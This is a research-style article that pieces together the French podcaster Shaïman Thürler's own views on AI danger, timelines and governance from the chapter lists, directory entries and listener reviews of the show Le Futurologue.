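# Shaïman Thürler's stated views on AI danger, timelines and governance

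## Who Shaïman Thürler is and where their own views are recorded

Shaïman Thürler is the creator and host of *Le Futurologue* ("The Futurologist"), a French-language podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence. Most episodes are long interviews with researchers, writers and entrepreneurs. Many deal with the dangers of AI, including deepfakes, cybercrime, the power of the big technology companies, and the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Thürler has therefore spent many hours publicly discussing how dangerous AI is, when the most capable systems may arrive, and whether anyone should slow them down, but their own views on these questions are much harder to find.

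These conversations use a few terms that need defining. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills millions is not existential if civilisation can recover. *General AI* (*IA générale*, or AGI in English) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. *Alignment* is the technical work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. *Governance* covers the laws, institutions and agreements that control how AI is built and used. Someone with bad aims could still use a perfectly aligned system, which would be a failure of governance.

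Pause IA, a French campaign group that works on governance, calls for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. delaware's *AI: Existential threat or opportunity?* introduces Maxime Fournes as a co-founder of the group. He believes the risks could be as devastating as the atomic bomb.

A *Bayesian bet* (*pari bayésien*) is a personal probability for an uncertain event, which its holder revises as evidence arrives. The holder multiplies their starting odds by the ratio of how likely the new evidence would be if the event were coming to how likely it would be if it were not. As an illustration, someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence three times as likely if the event is coming moves them to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Because one strong piece of news can double a bet, a bet without a date is of little use.

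### The channel

The podcast directory Rephonic listed 113 episodes of *Le Futurologue* in December 2025 and dated the show's start to four years earlier, around 2021. It describes the show as weekly, with interviews, debates and analyses. Another directory entry, My Podcast Data's *Discover detailed insights for Le Futurologue Podcast*, lists only 80 episodes, one every fourteen days, and mentions only interviews. This entry is undated but presumably older. If episodes came out fortnightly from the start, 80 of them took about three years, which would date the entry to around 2024 or early 2025. Episodes averaged an hour and 26 minutes, making roughly 115 hours of recordings before the show went weekly.

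The episode notes that My Podcast Data reproduces don't show whether the channel began with AI or turned to it later. The channel's name and some of its subjects are broader than AI. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron discusses screens and "deathbots" (chatbots that imitate a dead person), and an internet entrepreneur discusses what might come after the web, though both episodes are partly about AI. Lê Nguyên Hoang, an AI security researcher who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, appears in an episode about polarisation, conspiracy theories and Bitcoin. The notes carry no dates, and only one episode can be roughly dated from its contents. The journalist Gérald Holubowicz's interview on deepfakes has a chapter on the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, so it must be later than the end of December 2023, when the newspaper filed the case.

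The show has a modest audience. Rephonic listed it 38th among technology podcasts in France on Apple Podcasts, with an average of 4.6 stars from 52 ratings. Thürler asks listeners for money through Tipeee, Patreon and PayPal, and the show notes also include a discount code for Hostinger, a web-hosting company. No grant from an AI safety funder has been found.

### Why the questions do not count

It is safest to count as Thürler's views only what Thürler asserts in their own voice. Interviewers may not believe much of what they say, because they often raise a sceptical listener's objection or grant a premise to see where the guest takes it. This rule excludes Thürler's questions to guests, the guests' answers, and a listener's complaint on Apple Podcasts that the host is against AI.

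Another interview with Hoang shows why the rule needs to be this strict. The notes list a chapter called "Faut-il mettre l'IA en pause ?" ("Should we pause AI?") at 58:26, and the next chapter, on what to think of OpenAI, begins a little over four minutes later. This shows roughly how long the two discussed a pause, but not what Thürler thinks of one. Thürler might favour a pause and want Hoang's support, think the idea hopeless and want to hear it defended, or have no settled opinion and be asking because the audience wants to know. The heading may not even match the wording of the question, since someone wrote it as a label for the notes.

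The wording of the pause question doesn't indicate a position either, because this channel uses "Faut-il" ("should we") to label topics. Other chapters ask whether to ban deepfakes, whether to release AI systems as open source, whether to have relationships with AIs and whether to be kind to machines.

Treating the premises of Thürler's questions as Thürler's own views would also produce contradictions. The same interview with Hoang opens on the dark side of recommendation algorithms, which choose what a person sees next on a platform such as YouTube. A chapter five minutes later covers whether those algorithms might be beneficial, and a later one covers why anyone should focus on them at all. An episode on Pause IA goes straight from the group's actions and demands to whether a pause is "vraiment faisable" ("really feasible"). This looks like ordinary, competent interviewing, in which the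 host challenges what the guest has just said.

Some headings are worded as claims, which makes them easier to mistake for Thürler's own views. The Pause IA episode, for example, has chapters titled "L'autocratie des Big Tech" and "Les stades du déni de l'IA" ("The stages of AI denial"). Thürler quite possibly wrote these titles, but they could just as well summarize the guest's argument, and we can't tell which without the conversation itself. The headings show only that the subject came up and roughly how long it lasted.

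### Where Thürler speaks in person

The best source is an episode in which Thürler answers questions instead of asking them. My Podcast Data has its chapter list but no title or date. The chapter headings address the host as *tu*, and the last one, at the forty-minute mark, is a review of *Le Futurologue* and its future. The questions include one about Thürler's Bayesian bet on general AI and one objecting that the channel dwells too much on danger. The replies are Thürler's own statements, but the chapter list includes only the questions. Rephonic advertises full transcripts of the show's episodes, so the replies may well exist in writing, but its public page has no transcripts.

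Thürler has also been a guest on other people's shows. In late 2025, the notes to one episode of *Le Futurologue* directed listeners to "my interview" and "my debate" on the podcast of someone named Alexandre, without giving a surname or the podcast's name. Both recordings date from then or earlier, but their exact dates are unknown. Alexandre may have been Thürler's guest that week, because the notes to neighbouring episodes have a link to a guest's book or YouTube channel in the same spot.

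One dated guest appearance is a 53-minute episode of the French podcast *Esprit IA*, which PodcastAI lists under 30 April 2025 with "Le Futurologue", presumably Thürler, as the guest. This could be the interview on Alexandre's podcast, but PodcastAI does not name the host of *Esprit IA*, and only one of the podcast's five most recent episodes features *Le Futurologue*, whereas Alexandre's podcast had two recordings. (The title of the July 2025 episode includes the name Alex Tsicopoulos, but in the place where the other titles name the guest.) The title of Thürler's episode calls AI a mortal risk for humanity, but that claim may not be Thürler's own. The neighbouring episodes have similarly attention-grabbing titles, such as one on surviving mass unemployment caused by AI, which suggests that the podcast's makers write them.

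On *Le Futurologue* itself, Thürler's opinions are most likely to appear in the analyses that the show's description promises and in the videos on Thürler's "main channel". That term comes from a question in the question-and-answer episode, and the channel is apparently distinct from the podcast. A person presenting an analysis alone cannot leave the opinions to a guest. The interview introductions are less promising because they leave time to state an opinion but not to argue for it at length. The one before Hoang's interview on recommendation algorithms lasts 81 seconds, and Tisseron's episode has seven seconds of introduction followed by 70 seconds presenting the guest.

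Thürler also works as a public speaker, or at least offers to, since the show notes regularly link to a speaker's website. A talk would be a good source because speakers normally have to defend their own position throughout, but the notes don't name any talk or venue. They also point to Discord and Facebook, where Thürler may have answered listeners informally. A signature on an open letter about AI would also record Thürler's views, since signing a letter means adopting its text, but no such signature has been established.

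*What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists *Le Futurologue* among French-language channels with roughly AI safety content, alongside Science4All, *The Flares* and *Monsieur Phi*. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Chana Messinger, who works on the video programme of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published the survey in September 2025 and updated it that December. Messinger copied the passage about these channels from a comment by a user called Matrice, so the classification is Matrice's judgement of the channel, not Thürler's description of their own position. The passage tags Thürler, Hoang and Gaëtan Selle of *The Flares* with @ signs but names Thibaut Giraud of *Monsieur Phi* in plain text, which suggests that Thürler has an account on the forum.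 No posts or comments from that account have been found.

Nothing from 2026 in Thürler's own words has turned up either. The writing that is plainly Thürler's is practical. It consists of links and appeals for support in the show notes, and a short message with a five-star rating, posted on Apple Podcasts in about 2021. In the message, Thürler introduces themself as the podcast's creator and asks listeners to leave a rating and a review to make the work more visible.

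## What Thürler has said about the danger, the timing and what to do

Thürler has answered the main questions about AI risk at least once, in the question-and-answer episode. The episode's chapter list shows the questions and the length of each answer. No transcript was found, nor any probability, date or policy position in Thürler's own words.

### The question-and-answer episode

Thürler is almost certainly the person answering. My Podcast Data lists one chapter on how "you" organise the making of a podcast and another on whether the studio where "your" podcasts now take place is too expensive. Nobody would ask a guest those questions. The questions probably came from listeners, because one is a criticism in the first person and another includes a long explanation in brackets, which looks more like a typed comment than speech.

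The episode's title is unknown, but its position in the directory gives a rough date. Its chapters are listed before those of the Pause IA episode and the deepfake interview, and podcast directories usually put the newest episodes first. If this one does, the episode came out after the deepfake interview, so no earlier than the last days of 2023, and before someone compiled the entry, probably in 2024 or early 2025. Any forecast in it is therefore likely to be at least about two years old. A Bayesian bet is supposed to change with the evidence, so even a full transcript might not show what Thürler would bet today.

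The question about that bet comes at 3:30, and the answer runs for six and a half minutes, longer than any other answer in the first forty minutes. The question covers both the arrival of general AI and the scenarios that might follow. As an invented example, suppose one hypothetical person gives general AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Another gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by then and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Both put the chance of general AI arriving by 2035 and ending in catastrophe at 6 percent, but the first has more reason to prepare for general AI soon, while the second has more reason to want it stopped. A single figure for the chance of disaster would hide that difference, so a useful answer from Thürler would have to include both the odds of arrival and the odds of each scenario.

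At 10:04 the subject changes to the best ways to reduce the risks that AIs cause. Thürler spends six minutes on this, almost as long as on the bet. The topic could cover anything from deepfakes to human extinction, and these need different remedies. A tool that detects fake videos would not help with a general AI that its makers cannot control. Thürler had enough time to rank alignment research, regulation, a slowdown and a pause, but may have discussed only one or two of them. There is no evidence that a pause came up.

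### What Thürler asks guests about governance

The interviews show which policy questions Thürler thinks are worth an audience's time, though they are no substitute for that answer. In the interview with Hoang that covers a pause, five chapters on regulation and market power take up 38 minutes of roughly an hour and a half. More than half of those 38 minutes are spent on a single chapter about competitiveness versus safety, cybercrime and the "présomption de non-conformité" ("presumption of non-compliance"). Under this presumption, regulators treat a product as breaking the rules until its maker shows that it complies, much as they keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. Hoang may have steered the conversation there, so the chapter's length is weak evidence of Thürler's own priorities.

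Repeated questions are better evidence, since Thürler had to bring the subject up again with someone else. A pause comes up with both Hoang and Pause IA, but whether to pause AI and whether a pause is feasible are different questions. Someone could want every leading developer to stop but doubt that the American and Chinese ones would do so together. So if Thürler has called a pause unrealistic somewhere, that would not mean they oppose one.

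Thürler also raises open source twice, with Hoang and in an interview about the existential risk of automation. Open source here means publishing an AI system so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This lets outsiders study the system and depend less on a few large companies, but it also lets them remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The guest in the automation interview is apparently an AI safety researcher on the board of EffiSciences, a French organisation that promotes research on major world problems. Thürler's interviews normally end with the guest's "message to humanity", but this one continues with three more chapters, on whether AIs will align themselves, AI capabilities that the public can't access, and open source. These may be extra questions from Thürler or from listeners.

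Many of the questions are about whether a remedy could work in practice. The automation interview spends nearly ten minutes on solutions, four and a half on alignment versus governance, and then seven on whether there is reason to be optimistic about implementing the solutions. With Hoang, Thürler spends six minutes on the speed of legislation compared with that of AI. The difference is a problem for any law that names particular systems or techniques, because these may be out of date by the time the law takes effect. These chapters and the question about whether a pause is feasible suggest that Thürler wants to know, whether as a supporter or a sceptic, how a proposal would get past governments and companies.

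Timing gets less attention in the interviews. Thürler and Hoang talk for under four minutes about when AI will reach human level, and the Pause IA episode has a roughly three-minute chapter on whether a point of no return is near. Thürler's own answer about general AI is longer than either.

Thürler has also linked to "my interview" with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie on the risks of AI in the show notes for another episode, which Rephonic reproduces. Segerie heads CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The link suggests that Thürler thinks listeners should hear Segerie's case, though not necessarily that Thürler accepts his conclusions.

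### The complaint that the channel is one-sided

At 16:27 in the question-and-answer episode, a listener objects that the channel focuses too much on AI's dangers and not on its potential. In about late 2024, an Apple Podcasts reviewer made the same complaint more harshly and gave the show two stars. The reviewer found the guests and questions heavily slanted, except for Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and entrepreneur who writes enthusiastically about technology. The reviewer also wrote that the show makes only the case against AI and takes an ideological rather than scientific approach.

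The chapter lists partly support this. They include cybercrime, the persuasive power of AI, the existential risk of automation and the dangers of a universal basic income. Chapters on what AI might do for people are much harder to find, and the one on whether recommendation algorithms might be beneficial lasts about three minutes. Still, the reviewer goes too far in saying that the show covers only the negative. Thürler invited Alexandre, and gave another entrepreneur eight minutes on Juice, his own app for AI-generated audio. Another reviewer gave the show one star partly because of Alexandre.

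The complaint matters most when deciding whether to pause AI, because that decision requires knowing what harm the delay would do. If AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, a pause would mean that some people die waiting for them, and a listener who hears only about the dangers cannot weigh those deaths against the risks. But listeners already hear plenty about AI's potential from the companies that sell it, so one channel may reasonably specialise in the dangers. An extinction would also be irreversible, whereas most benefits delayed by a pause would still arrive eventually. It is not known whether Thürler made either of these last two arguments.

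Thürler's reply lasts less than two and a half minutes. The only clue to its content is the next question, which is whether Thürler "therefore" ("donc") plans to keep making videos for the main channel. "Therefore" suggests that the reply had turned to the main channel's future, perhaps because that channel's videos differed from the interviews. But whoever arranged the questions may have added the word just to link them.

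The next question is about "Antoine Daniel syndrome", named after a French YouTuber. The listener describes it as wanting every video to be better than the last, until the next one becomes too daunting to make. Listeners probably wouldn't ask this if new videos were appearing regularly on the main channel, so Thürler seems to have been making few of them at the time. That would help explain why their own opinions are so hard to find.

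### Other appearances and changes of view

The debate on Alexandre's podcast would probably be the best test of Thürler's position, because an opponent has a reason to challenge its weak points. The motion and the opponent are unknown, and Alexandre could have been either the opponent or the moderator. The content of the interview on the same podcast is also unknown, and there is no record of what the guest said in the *Esprit IA* episode of April 2025. There are currently no two dated statements to compare, but if the question-and-answer episode dates from 2024, these recordings could show whether Thürler's views changed over the following year or so.

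In the question-and-answer episode, Thürler spends almost ten minutes discussing changes of mind about suffering-centred ethics, meditation, stoicism, the banality of evil, osteopathy and free will. The headings don't show the direction of any change, so Thürler may have become more or less favourable to osteopathy, for instance. None of the six subjects is about AI, but Thürler could have mentioned a change in their forecast half an hour earlier, when answering the question about the Bayesian bet.

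The first and longest of the six could still affect how Thürler ranks the dangers. Suffering-centred ethics prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. People who hold this view may worry less about extinction in itself, since a world without sentient beings contains no suffering, and more about a future in which enormous numbers of beings suffer. Two people who assign the same odds to every AI scenario could therefore disagree about which one to work hardest to prevent.
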